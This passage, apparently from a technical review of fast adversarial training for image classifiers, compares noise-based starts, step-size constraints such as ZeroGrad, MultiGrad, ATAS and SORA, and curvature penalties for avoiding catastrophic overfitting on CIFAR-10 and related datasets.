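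Longer training causes the same failure at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained 25 networks with RS-FGSM at this budget, using different random seeds. They planned 100 epochs with the stepped learning rate common in PGD-AT, but every run collapsed before epoch 70. The runs that lasted beyond the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 50, became more robust than the standard 30-epoch version before they collapsed. The short schedule therefore avoids the collapse but gives up some robustness.

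### Does noise help by shrinking the perturbation?

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied, but the corner-only PGD experiment is evidence against this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed the simpler explanation that noise followed by clipping makes the perturbation smaller. The error of FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations.

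The size is easy to calculate if the gradient's signs are independent of the noise. Set ε = 1 and consider a coordinate whose gradient is positive:

1. The start is uniform between −1 and 1, so after a step of 1.25 the coordinate is uniform between 0.25 and 2.25.
2. With probability 0.625 it lies above 1, and clipping returns it to 1.
3. Otherwise it is uniform between 0.25 and 1, where its average square is 0.4375.
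4. The overall average square is 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.4375 = 0.789, and the square root of this is 0.89.

An RS-FGSM perturbation therefore has a root-mean-square size of 0.89ε per coordinate, compared with ε for FGSM. The same method gives the sizes of the other attacks' perturbations. The last column gives the average distance a coordinate moves in the direction of its gradient sign, which is the part of the perturbation that reliably raises the loss.

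| Attack | Start | Step | Clipped to ±ε? | RMS size | Average move along the gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | ε | No need | ε | ε |
| R+FGSM | ε/2 or −ε/2 | ε/2 | No need | 0.71ε | 0.50ε |
| RS-FGSM | Uniform in ±ε | 1.25ε | Yes | 0.89ε | 0.86ε |
| N-FGSM | Uniform in ±2ε | ε | No | 1.53ε | ε |

At ε = 8/255, a size of 0.89ε is about 7/255, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM without noise, using a step of 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from RS-FGSM, while FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%. Perturbation size may also explain why RS-FGSM fails with a step of 16/255. A step of 2ε moves every coordinate to the edge of the box wherever it started, so the perturbation is as large as that of FGSM with the full step.

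These are good reasons to think that shrinkage explains much of what RS-FGSM achieves at 8/255. But it fails as a general account of noise, and an experiment by Wong and colleagues already points to the problem. They trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with either R+FGSM's start or their own, and with either a half or a full step, using ten seeds for each. The sizes below come from the same calculation.

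| Start | Step | RMS size | Robust accuracy, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/2 or −ε/2 | ε/2 | 0.71ε | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| ε/2 or −ε/2 | ε | 0.79ε | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform in ±ε | ε/2 | 0.66ε | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform in ±ε | ε | 0.82ε | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The most robust networks came from the largest perturbations. But switching from R+FGSM's start to uniform noise barely changed the perturbation size, and it raised accuracy by 38 points with the half step and 60 with the full step. MNIST is an unusual dataset, and the first two rows are in some doubt because the formula in the paper's appendix omits the sign function in R+FGSM. Even so, the results are hard to explain by perturbation size alone.

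N-FGSM is stronger evidence. Its perturbations are 1.53 times as large as FGSM's, yet it does not collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets where FGSM and RS-FGSM both do. Even measured from the noisy point, where N-FGSM computes the gradient, its step is ε in every coordinate, the same as FGSM's. Noise must therefore have a stabilising effect of its own.

### Noise as a way back from collapse

Li and colleagues suggested that the random start helps a network recover when its robustness collapses. They measured accuracy every 10 batches during the last five epochs of a 30-epoch RS-FGSM run that had appeared to go well. Robust accuracy dropped suddenly and then recovered within a few batches, so measuring it once per epoch would have missed the drop. They proposed that a collapsed network masks its gradients near the image, but a random start sometimes lands where the gradient is still informative,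 and training on the resulting examples soon restores robustness. As training continues and the learning rate falls, the random start succeeds less often, until the network no longer recovers.

To test this, they removed the noise and trained with plain FGSM. They checked PGD accuracy on held-out images every 20 batches and, whenever it had dropped sharply, switched to PGD-10 for a few batches to restore it. The network collapsed repeatedly but regained its robustness each time, while an RS-FGSM run on the same schedule collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

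The experiment shows that collapse is reversible if the trainer acts quickly, and that noise is not essential. It does not show that noise works by helping networks recover. Li and colleagues saw far fewer collapses when they combined the random start with the PGD rescue than when they used the rescue alone, so noise also prevents collapses. A theory based only on recovery does not explain this.

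The rescue rule is useful whatever the explanation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it allowed longer training and raised robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 46.14% to 48.43%. Training took 28 minutes, compared with 12 for RS-FGSM and 166 for PGD-AT, which reached 51.74%. To check whether the recovered network had learned to resist only PGD, Li and colleagues tested it right after a rescue against PGD-10 and three other attacks. The lowest accuracy was 38.68%, under FAB, compared with 40.22% under PGD-10.

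The method can also serve as a warm-up for PGD training. A network trained for 70 epochs with the rescue rule at 4/255, then for fewer than ten with PGD at 8/255, reached 53.09% in 41 minutes. Part of its lead over PGD-AT came from the smaller perturbation budget early in training, since PGD-AT with the same change of budget reached 52.14%.

### N-FGSM: noise as part of the image

de Jorge and colleagues treat noise as data augmentation, like the random crops and flips that most image training uses. The trainer makes a noisy copy of the picture and then attacks the copy. The noise no longer has to fit inside the attacker's budget, and there is no reason to clip the result around the original picture. For each batch, N-FGSM does the following:

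1. Draw noise η uniformly, with each coordinate between −k and k. The default is k = 2ε.
2. Add it to the picture: x′ = x + η.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′ and set x″ = x′ + α·sign ∇ₓL(x′). The default is α = ε.
4. Update the weights on x″ with the original label.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) arrived at the same idea by simplifying GradAlign. Its method treats the noise as part of the image and starts the perturbation from zero at the noisy copy.

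Clipping the perturbation to the limit ε can cancel some or all of the gradient step. Suppose ε = 8, the noise in one coordinate is +12 and the gradient is positive. The attack moves the coordinate to 20, and clipping returns it to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also have given 8, so the gradient step contributed nothing. Without clipping, noise followed by a step of ε moves a coordinate by ε along its gradient sign on average. With clipping, the average is 0.75ε for noise of up to ε in either direction and 0.5ε for noise of up to 2ε. De Jorge and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in trained networks, where clipping lowered robust accuracy and did more harm as the noise grew.

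Their tests also include two networks that differ only in clipping, both trained with noise of ε and a step of 1.25ε. The clipped version, which is RS-FGSM, had 46.08% robust accuracy and 84.05% clean accuracy. The unclipped version had 49.68% and 77.32%. Removing the clip therefore raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points, since the network trained on larger perturbations. The trade-off is milder at the default step of ε, where the unclipped version had 48.16% robust and 81.57% clean accuracy.

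**Noise size.** The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, for different amounts of unclipped noise.

| Noise range k | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| 16/255 | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

At the default step of 8/255, FGSM without noise collapsed, but the amount of noise made almost no difference. At 10/255, the network collapsed with the smallest noise but not with more. Going from the smallest noise to the largest at this step size increases the perturbation from 1.28ε to 1.70ε, so here a larger perturbation prevented the collapse. The shape of the noise does not seem to matter, since Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly identical results.

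When de Jorge and colleagues trained a network on uniform noise alone, with no gradient step, it gained some robustness at small perturbation budgets but very little at large ones. Increasing the gradient step size reduced clean accuracy much faster than increasing the noise did.

Why noise stabilises training is less clear. After training, the loss surface of an N-FGSM network was nearly linear along the attack direction, like that of a GradAlign network. A second-order approximation suggests a reason. Averaging the loss over the noise adds about k²/6 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each coordinate. These derivatives are large and positive when the loss is low at the image and rises steeply just beside it, as Tramèr and colleagues found. Training on noisy copies therefore discourages such a loss. The approximation is crude at k = 16/255, and the explanation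 is still a plausible hypothesis.

### N-FGSM under stronger attacks

de Jorge and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack at budgets up to 16/255. The results are averages over several seeds on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | FGSM, AutoAttack | GradAlign, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.99% | 65.65% | 66.06% | 67.09% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 44.11% | 44.36% | 48.12% |
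| 12/255 | 0.00% | 28.66% | 30.45% | 36.43% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 18.40% | 19.00% | 27.67% |

N-FGSM does make models more robust, but evaluating with PGD overestimates their robustness by 3.8 points at 8/255 and 8.7 at 16/255. The comparison with GradAlign holds under the stronger attack. The two methods are about equally robust at 8/255, even though N-FGSM needs no more passes than FGSM. N-FGSM's lead of 1.8 points at 12/255 is much larger than the variation between seeds, but its lead of 0.6 points at 16/255 is not.

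Multi-step training remains more robust than N-FGSM. Under PGD-50-10, the lead of PGD-10 training grew from 3.2 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 to 4.6 points at 16/255. Two-step PGD training led N-FGSM by 1.5 points at 8/255 but collapsed in some runs at 14/255 and 16/255.

N-FGSM's default settings work in most of the experiments. SVHN at 12/255 needed noise of 3ε. A wider network needed 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a shorter step on SVHN at the two largest budgets. On ImageNet, de Jorge and colleagues used less noise and a learning-rate schedule they had found suited N-FGSM. There, N-FGSM had 17.12% robust accuracy at 6/255, only slightly more than RS-FGSM's 16.49%, while plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%.

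Strong noise does not prevent robust overfitting either. On a long schedule, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at its best checkpoint to 36.56% at its final one. The short schedule ended at 48.12%, so training longer gained at most 0.36 percentage points, even at the best checkpoint.

### Perturbations remembered from earlier epochs

Noise carries no information about the picture, so a perturbation that raised the loss on the same picture one epoch ago might be a better start, provided the network has not changed much since. In the one-dimensional example with its peak at 4, a step of 2 from zero reaches only 2. If the next epoch starts from there, another step of 2 reaches the peak. The attack then accumulates PGD steps over several epochs, while training computes only one step per epoch.

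ATTA, a 2020 method by Haizhong Zheng and colleagues, stores a perturbation for every training picture, starts the next epoch's attack from it, and saves the result. Random crops and flips complicate this because a perturbation computed on a flipped picture doesn't fit the unflipped one. ATTA therefore transforms the perturbation along with the picture and reverses the transformation before saving. It also periodically discards the stored perturbations and starts again, because old steps were computed on earlier versions of the network.

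FGSM-PGI, a family of methods published in 2022 by Xiaojun Jia and colleagues, takes the attack's starting point from the previous batch, the previous epoch, or a running combination of the gradients from all earlier epochs. It also penalises differences between the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack step, to keep them from changing abruptly between the two points.

Storing one perturbation for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures takes 154 million numbers, or 0.6 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. The version of FGSM-PGI that combines earlier gradients needs about twice that, because it also stores a running gradient for each picture. This is manageable on CIFAR-10, but one set of perturbations for ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 770 gigabytes. Starting from the previous batch's perturbations needs almost no memory, but they were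 computed for different pictures.

### Learned and universal starts

A network can also generate the starting perturbation. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, also from 2022, Jia and colleagues trained a small generator alongside the classifier. The generator takes the picture and the classifier's gradient at that picture, and outputs the perturbation from which the one-step attack begins. Its weights take up extra memory, but it stores nothing for each picture.

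A learned start adds computation. The classifier needs one pass to supply the generator's input, another for the attack step and a third for the weight update. Two-step PGD (PGD-2) needs as many, so it is the right baseline. If the generator does no better than an ordinary first gradient step, it only adds complexity.

FGSM-UAP, a 2024 method, replaces the stored perturbations with universal ones, which fool the network on many pictures at once. It builds on the observation that a perturbation remembered across epochs has to work on a differently cropped and flipped version of its picture each time. Such a perturbation is already universal for the versions of that picture, so sharing it more widely loses less than one might expect. The method keeps one perturbation for the whole dataset, or one for each class or group of similar pictures, and updates it during training. This removes the memory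 problem, since one perturbation for CIFAR-10 takes 12 kilobytes and ten class-specific ones take 123.

LIET, from 2025, is based on the same suspicion as the backdoor account of collapse. The LIET paper reports that after a collapse, some of the label information in a perturbation transfers from one picture to another. LIET uses selected samples to capture the transferable part and removes it during training. It also smooths the target labels so that they reveal less. This gives another reason why informed starts might help. If a start already contains the label information, the network has less to gain from the attack step.

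### Separating the start from the penalty

FGSM-PGI and LIET combine their starts with a penalty on changes in the network's output. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes LIET's penalty as a version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. A good score for either method could come from the start, the penalty or both. Separating their effects requires one training run with the informed start and no penalty, and another with the penalty and a random start.

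Wong and colleagues' comparison of starts most clearly isolates the effect of a remembered start. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.01% for random noise. This is evidence against starting from another picture's perturbation, but not against reusing one from the same picture.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* combines a uniform random start and an output penalty with a modified attack step, and reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. LIET's published figure is 49.99%. The difference suggests that removing label information, as LIET does, adds at most a few tenths of a point to what noise and a penalty can achieve, but the comparison is imperfect because the two methods use different attack steps.

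de Jorge and colleagues ran a more complete test with two other penalties, GAT and NuAT, which also limit changes in the output. Both normally use random noise that takes one of two values in each coordinate. They trained each penalty with this start and with N-FGSM's, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty | Start | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N-FGSM | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
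| GAT | Its own | 50.98% | 14.93% | 1.25% |
| GAT | N-FGSM | 51.80% | 38.71% | 27.87% |
| NuAT | Its own | 50.10% | 17.54% | 3.29% |
| NuAT | N-FGSM | 51.12% | 38.24% | 29.19% |

At 8/255 the penalty matters more than the start. Adding a penalty to N-FGSM gained 3.0 to 3.7 points, while replacing the penalty method's own start with N-FGSM's gained about 1. At 12/255 N-FGSM's start adds more than 20 points, because it prevents a collapse that the penalty alone does not. The figures would be lower under AutoAttack, and one-step methods with penalties may lose more than N-FGSM does, so the gains at 8/255 are less certain than the collapses at larger budgets. An informed start would have to beat N-FGSM's noise under the same penalty to justify its extra memory or computation.

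## Constraining the perturbation itself

FGSM moves every coordinate of an image by the same distance, whether the gradient there is large or almost zero. Several methods instead leave some coordinates out of the step or adjust the step's length. They add no term to the training loss, and some need no more gradient computations than FGSM. However, a network trained on milder perturbations may be weak against an attacker who uses the whole budget.

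### ZeroGrad: leaving out the smallest gradients

The sign function treats a tiny gradient entry like a large one. If a weight update moves an entry from 0.001 to −0.001, the perturbation in that coordinate flips from ε to −ε. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute catastrophic overfitting to such flips. Networks tend to have more near-zero input gradients as they become robust, which would explain why the collapse comes late in training.

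Their evidence is a CIFAR-10 run of RS-FGSM, which takes one step from a random start. In the epoch of the collapse, both the weights and the perturbations for a fixed batch changed abruptly. The perturbations did not jump when the researchers set the smallest 35% of gradient entries to zero. The jump and the collapse therefore coincide, but a collapse would change the perturbations whatever its cause. The paper's mathematical argument is also doubtful because it uses the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights, which ordinary training never computes because it treats the perturbation as fixed.

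Curvature gives a better reason to drop small gradients, as Teymourian and colleagues argue. In a simplified version that treats each coordinate separately, suppose the slope starts at |gᵢ| and falls at a rate cᵢ. A move of ε then changes the loss by

ε|gᵢ| − cᵢε²/2

This is negative if |gᵢ| is less than cᵢε/2, so a full step along a small gradient can lower the loss. If the curvature is weak, leaving the coordinate unperturbed gives up only a small increase in loss, because its gradient is small.

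For each picture, ZeroGrad does the following:

1. Draw a random start from the box and compute the gradient there.
2. Set the fraction q of gradient entries with the smallest absolute values to zero.
3. Take a step of 2ε along the signs of the remaining entries, and clip the result to the box.

A step of 2ε takes each remaining coordinate to the edge of the box, while the dropped coordinates keep their random noise. With q = 0.35 and ε = 8/255, the average absolute change should be 0.65 × 8 + 0.35 × 4 = 6.6 pixel levels out of 255, and Golgooni and colleagues measured 6.5. RS-FGSM with its usual step averaged 6.8, so the two methods train on perturbations of similar size. RS-FGSM collapsed when Wong and colleagues tested it with a step of 2ε, so dropping coordinates helps stabilise training.

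The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with training times for 30 epochs on one graphics card. It includes MultiGrad, which the same paper introduced. The PGD accuracies for RS-FGSM, GradAlign and PGD-2 come from earlier work by Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

| Method | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 45.10% | 43.21% | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad, q = 0.35 | 47.55% | 43.48% | 22.6 |
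| MultiGrad, N = 3 | 47.85% | 44.39% | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 44.54% | 87.9 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | – | 33.8 |

ZeroGrad's lead over RS-FGSM shrinks from 2.5 points under PGD to 0.3 under AutoAttack. With only two training seeds, 0.3 points is no evidence of a gain. ZeroGrad is more stable, however. On CIFAR-100, RS-FGSM with its usual step size collapsed to 0.00%, while ZeroGrad kept 25.08% under PGD and 21.15% under AutoAttack.

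This stability depends on q. Too small a value allows the collapse, and too large a value weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 48.00% at q = 0.3 to 45.98% at q = 0.5. Golgooni and colleagues used 0.35 on CIFAR-10, 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN. They suspect SVHN needs a large q because much of each house-number photograph is background. Even at 0.7, robustness on SVHN declined during training, so they kept the best checkpoint. That checkpoint had 39.42% accuracy under PGD but only 30.07% under AutoAttack, a gap wide enough to suggest gradient masking.

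They also propose adjusting q during training. The trainer starts with a small value and saves checkpoints. After a collapse, it returns to the last good checkpoint and continues with a larger q. A CIFAR-10 run completed 100 epochs with q raised from 0.25 to 0.45 in this way, but its best robust accuracy was 42.27%, well below that of the ordinary 30-epoch run.

### MultiGrad: keeping the signs that agree

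A small gradient can still be stable, so MultiGrad checks stability directly by computing the gradient at N random points in the box, usually three. It moves the coordinates whose sign is the same at every point by ε from the original picture and leaves the others unchanged. For example, the perturbation is ε in a coordinate with signs +, + and +, and zero in one with signs +, − and +.

Each coordinate moves by ε or not at all, so the average perturbation size divided by ε is the fraction of coordinates whose signs agree. Golgooni and colleagues measured an average size of 7.15 levels in the second epoch and 6.13 in the 52nd. With ε at 8 levels, the signs agreed on about 89% of coordinates early in training and 77% late, compared with 25% for three random signs. MultiGrad therefore keeps most of the FGSM step.

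The number of points, N, hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy under PGD was between 47.85% and 48.31% for every N from 2 to 5. MultiGrad therefore needs less tuning than ZeroGrad, and it did better on SVHN, with 38.20% under AutoAttack. But with N = 3 it needs four passes per update, one more than PGD-2, which was also slightly more robust under PGD. MultiGrad can compute its three attack gradients in parallel, while PGD-2 must run its steps in sequence, so MultiGrad makes most sense when there is spare hardware. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, MultiGrad's robust accuracy collapsed to 0.00% at ε = 16/255.

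### Training on the nearest error

Kim and colleagues keep all the coordinates and shorten the perturbation as a whole. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute a one-step perturbation δ from a random start.
2. Run the network on c evenly spaced points between the picture and its perturbed version: x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the nearest point that the network misclassifies. If it classifies them all correctly, train on x + δ.

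This finds errors that FGSM steps over, but it does not solve the inner maximisation. Suppose the network makes an error whenever the one-dimensional loss from earlier, δ(8 − δ)/16, exceeds 0.7. With c = 4, the method tests δ = 2, 4, 6 and 8, where the losses are 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0. It chooses δ = 2, the nearest error, where the loss is much higher than at FGSM's δ = 8 but still below the peak at δ = 4.

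The rule can weaken training considerably on a healthy network, where the loss usually keeps rising towards the edge of the box. If the network misclassifies a picture at a quarter of the perturbation, training uses only that quarter, so the hardest pictures get the weakest attacks and the network is not trained on stronger versions of them. This may be why the method did badly in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% accuracy under PGD, but they measured it on the training pictures.

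Training with a larger perturbation budget could compensate for the shorter perturbations. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that Kim and colleagues' method could use a larger budget where FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, but was still less robust than the method the paper proposes.

### ATAS: shorter steps for pictures with large gradients

ATAS sets each image's step size from its gradient norm. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), which introduced ATAS, trained models with RS-FGSM on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different gradient norms. As the step size grew, training collapsed first on the subsets with large norms, so ATAS takes shorter steps on such images.

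For each picture, it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient norm and updates it once per epoch. With the settings recommended for CIFAR-10, v gives equal weight to its old value and the new squared norm, and the step size is

α = 2cε / (c + √v), with c = 0.01

If the average is steady, a picture with a gradient norm of 0.01 gets a step of ε, and one with a norm of 0.03 gets ε/2. The step approaches 2ε as the gradient vanishes. Storing one number per picture takes almost no memory, but ATAS extends ATTA and also stores a starting perturbation for every picture. Teymourian and colleagues could not fit ATAS on their graphics card for Tiny-ImageNet.

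In their CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, ATAS had higher clean accuracy than RS-FGSM (87.25% against 82.61%), but its AutoAttack accuracy was more than five points lower, at 37.25%. At 12/255, ATAS's accuracy under PGD-10 averaged 12.08% with a standard deviation of 9.60 points, so shorter steps did not reliably prevent the collapse either.

### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues looked more closely at how attack length affects a collapsed network. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and another with PGD-10, then attacked both at several budgets.

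| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-10-trained, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% |

The PGD-trained network loses accuracy steadily as the perturbation grows, but the FGSM-trained network is far more accurate at 5/255 than at 3/255, even though the larger perturbation should be harder to resist. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to resist perturbations of certain lengths but not the lengths between them. Training with a larger ε moved the peak in accuracy to longer perturbations, which suggests that the network had adapted to the length used in training.

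The pattern also appears with steps in the opposite direction, which should lower the loss. On one collapsed network, accuracy was high after a step of −2/255 but fell sharply at −6/255.

Epsilon overfitting describes boundary distortion in more detail. Like the distortion in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch experiment, it may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

### PertAlign: a warning that needs no extra pass

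A one-step method computes the input gradient at the starting point of the attack. As in Free-AT, the backward pass of the weight update can also give an input gradient, here at the perturbed picture. PertAlign is the cosine between the two:

PertAlign = cos(∇ₓL(x + η), ∇ₓL(x + η + δ))

PertAlign measures the change along the attack direction, whereas gradient alignment uses a random nearby point and needs an extra pass. The loss tends to curve more along the attack direction, so PertAlign is often lower than gradient alignment.

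For a small step of size α in direction p,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)·‖(Hp)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient at the start, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and (Hp)⊥ is the part of Hp perpendicular to g. If the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), the formula gives 1 − 0.04/2 = 0.98, and the exact cosine is 0.981. If the gradient shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), PertAlign is 1 even though the slope has halved. PertAlign therefore measures changes in the gradient's direction but not in its length.

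In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches (roughly an eighth of an epoch) before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. The warning is therefore useful only to someone who monitors every batch. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using PertAlign in place of the repeated PGD checks in Li and colleagues' rescue rule. The traces show PertAlign dropping with robustness in many settings, but not how often it gives false alarms. Choosing a threshold may also be difficult, since the value can fall to about 0.7 in ResNets but stays near 1 in vision transformers.

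### The step size in SORA

SORA uses the same two gradients to set the length of the attack step. Along the sign direction p = sign(g), a quadratic approximation of the loss is

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2)·pᵀHp

If the loss curves downwards, this peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Computing H directly would take too long, but the gradient g′ after a step of size α shows how fast the slope falls. If r = p·g′/‖g‖₁, the ratio of the new slope to the old one, then

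α* = α / (1 − r)

In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 0.5 at the picture and 0.25 after a step of 2. This gives r = 0.5 and α* = 2/0.5 = 4, which is where the loss peaks. The full FGSM step to 8 gives a slope of −0.5, so r = −1 and again α* = 8/2 = 4. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic. If r is 1 or more, the slope has not fallen, and the best step is the longest one allowed.

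SORA departs from this result in several ways to save computation and keep training stable. It replaces the numerator with a constant α₀, averages r over past batches, and uses one α* for every picture in the next batch. It justifies the shared value by the fact that catastrophic overfitting affects all pictures together. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a random start η from the box, and compute g and p at x + η.
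2. For every colour channel of every pixel, draw a separate step size uniformly between 0 and α*.
3. Move each coordinate by its own step size in the direction of p. Keep the result in the valid pixel range, but do not clip it to the budget.
4. Run the network forward and backward on the perturbed picture, keep the input gradient g′, and update the weights.
5. Update the running average, r̄ ← 0.95r̄ + 0.05·p·g′/‖g‖₁, and set the next α* to α₀/(1 − r̄) or 2ε, whichever is smaller. If r̄ is 1 or more, use 2ε.

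The default α₀ is 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so at ε = 8/255 the step stays at its maximum until the average slope has fallen by about a third. PertAlign does not appear in this algorithm, because r also depends on the length of the gradient. In a version that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, r is PertAlign times ‖g′‖/‖g‖.

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum for all but a few early batches, so the adaptive step had almost no effect on the results. With α* at its maximum, SORA moves each coordinate by ε on average along its gradient sign, as does N-FGSM, which adds strong noise and does not clip. The RMS size of SORA's perturbation is about 1.29ε, compared with 1.53ε for N-FGSM. The two methods were about equally robust under AutoAttack, at 43.83% for SORA and 43.95% for N-FGSM.

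### The ablation on PathMNIST

The adaptive step matters more on PathMNIST, where α* changed throughout training. This dataset contains 28 × 28 pixel microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Teymourian and colleagues removed or altered one part of SORA at a time.

| Version | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| Without random step sizes | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
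| With clamped step sizes | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| Without the computed step size | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 averaged 43.56% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.66 points. Removing the computed step size lowered accuracy by 28 points, far more than chance could explain. Removing the random step sizes lowered it by only 0.21 points, well within the variation between seeds. The ablation therefore supports adapting the step to the curvature, but not the claim that varying the step between channels improves robustness. The random start, which remained in place, may already supply enough variety. The full method averaged 35.54% under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 also overstates its robustness.

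A fixed shorter step would be simpler than an adaptive one, but N-FGSM's results are good evidence for adapting the step, because no single length suited both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. Halving the step to ε/2 raised N-FGSM's PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

The constant α₀ still has to be chosen carefully. When Teymourian and colleagues calibrated it on PathMNIST, raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced PGD-10 accuracy to 19.90%, almost as low as without the computed step size. At 0.05, the step starts to shrink only after the slope has fallen by about 80%, which may be too late. When they reduced the maximum step from 2ε to 1.5ε, every setting they tried gave an accuracy between 40% and 47%.

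### Computation, tuning and robustness at full budget

The methods differ more in their memory and tuning needs than in their number of gradient passes.

| Method | Passes per update | Extra memory | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGrad | 2 | Negligible | q, which varies with the dataset and network |
| MultiGrad | N + 1, with N in parallel | N copies of the batch | N, usually 3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2, plus c forward passes | Small | c |
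| ATAS | 2 | Data stored for every picture | The averaging rate, c and the maximum step |
| SORA | 2 | Negligible | α₀, the averaging rate and the maximum step |

Teymourian and colleagues tested, at several budgets, how milder training perturbations affect robustness. All the networks below were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are accuracies under PGD.

| Training method | 3/255 | 9/255 | 17/255 |
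|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 74.26% | 36.61% | 6.21% |
| RS-FGSM | 71.76% | 41.89% | 10.64% |
| ZeroGrad | 70.72% | 43.75% | 12.50% |
| MultiGrad | 70.05% | 43.64% | 12.72% |
| SORA | 68.97% | 43.97% | 14.17% |
| PGD-10 | 70.50% | 45.94% | 16.96% |

ATAS is the most robust at 3/255 and the least robust at 9/255, so testing only at a small budget would rank it first. ZeroGrad and MultiGrad lose much less robustness at the larger budgets because most coordinates of their perturbations still move the full distance.

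The same trade-off appears within SORA when only its maximum step changes. On CIFAR-10, a maximum of 1.5ε gave 83.97% clean accuracy and 45.70% accuracy under PGD-10. With 2ε the figures were 79.84% and 48.70%, and with 2.5ε they were 75.87% and 49.36%. Going from 2ε to 2.5ε lowered clean accuracy by about four points and raised PGD-10 accuracy by less than one point.

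## Penalising curvature of the loss

SORA and ZeroGrad adapt the attack to a loss surface that has become curved. The trainer can instead keep the surface nearly linear by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with curvature within the perturbation budget. A single gradient step then almost solves the inner maximisation. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) treats better starting points and penalties of this kind as two ways to improve the examples that FGSM produces.

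The main methods measure curvature differently, and the table gives each method's measurement for the earlier one-dimensional loss, δ(8 − δ)/16 with ε = 8. The slope of this loss is 0.5 at the picture (δ = 0), zero at δ = 4 and −0.5 at δ = 8.

| Method | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Squared change in the gradient between the picture and a point along the FGSM direction | 1, for the point δ = 8 |
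| LLR | Largest gap in the box between the loss and its tangent line at the picture | 4, at δ = 8 or −8 |
| GradAlign | 1 minus the cosine between the gradients at the picture and at a random point | 0 for a random point below 4, 2 for one above; 0.5 on average |
| ELLE | Squared gap between the loss at a mixture of two random points and the same mixture of their losses | 1, for an equal mixture of δ = 0 and δ = 8 |

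Multiplying the loss by ten would multiply the CURE and ELLE values by 100 and the LLR value by 10, but leave GradAlign's unchanged.

### CURE: comparing gradients along the attack direction

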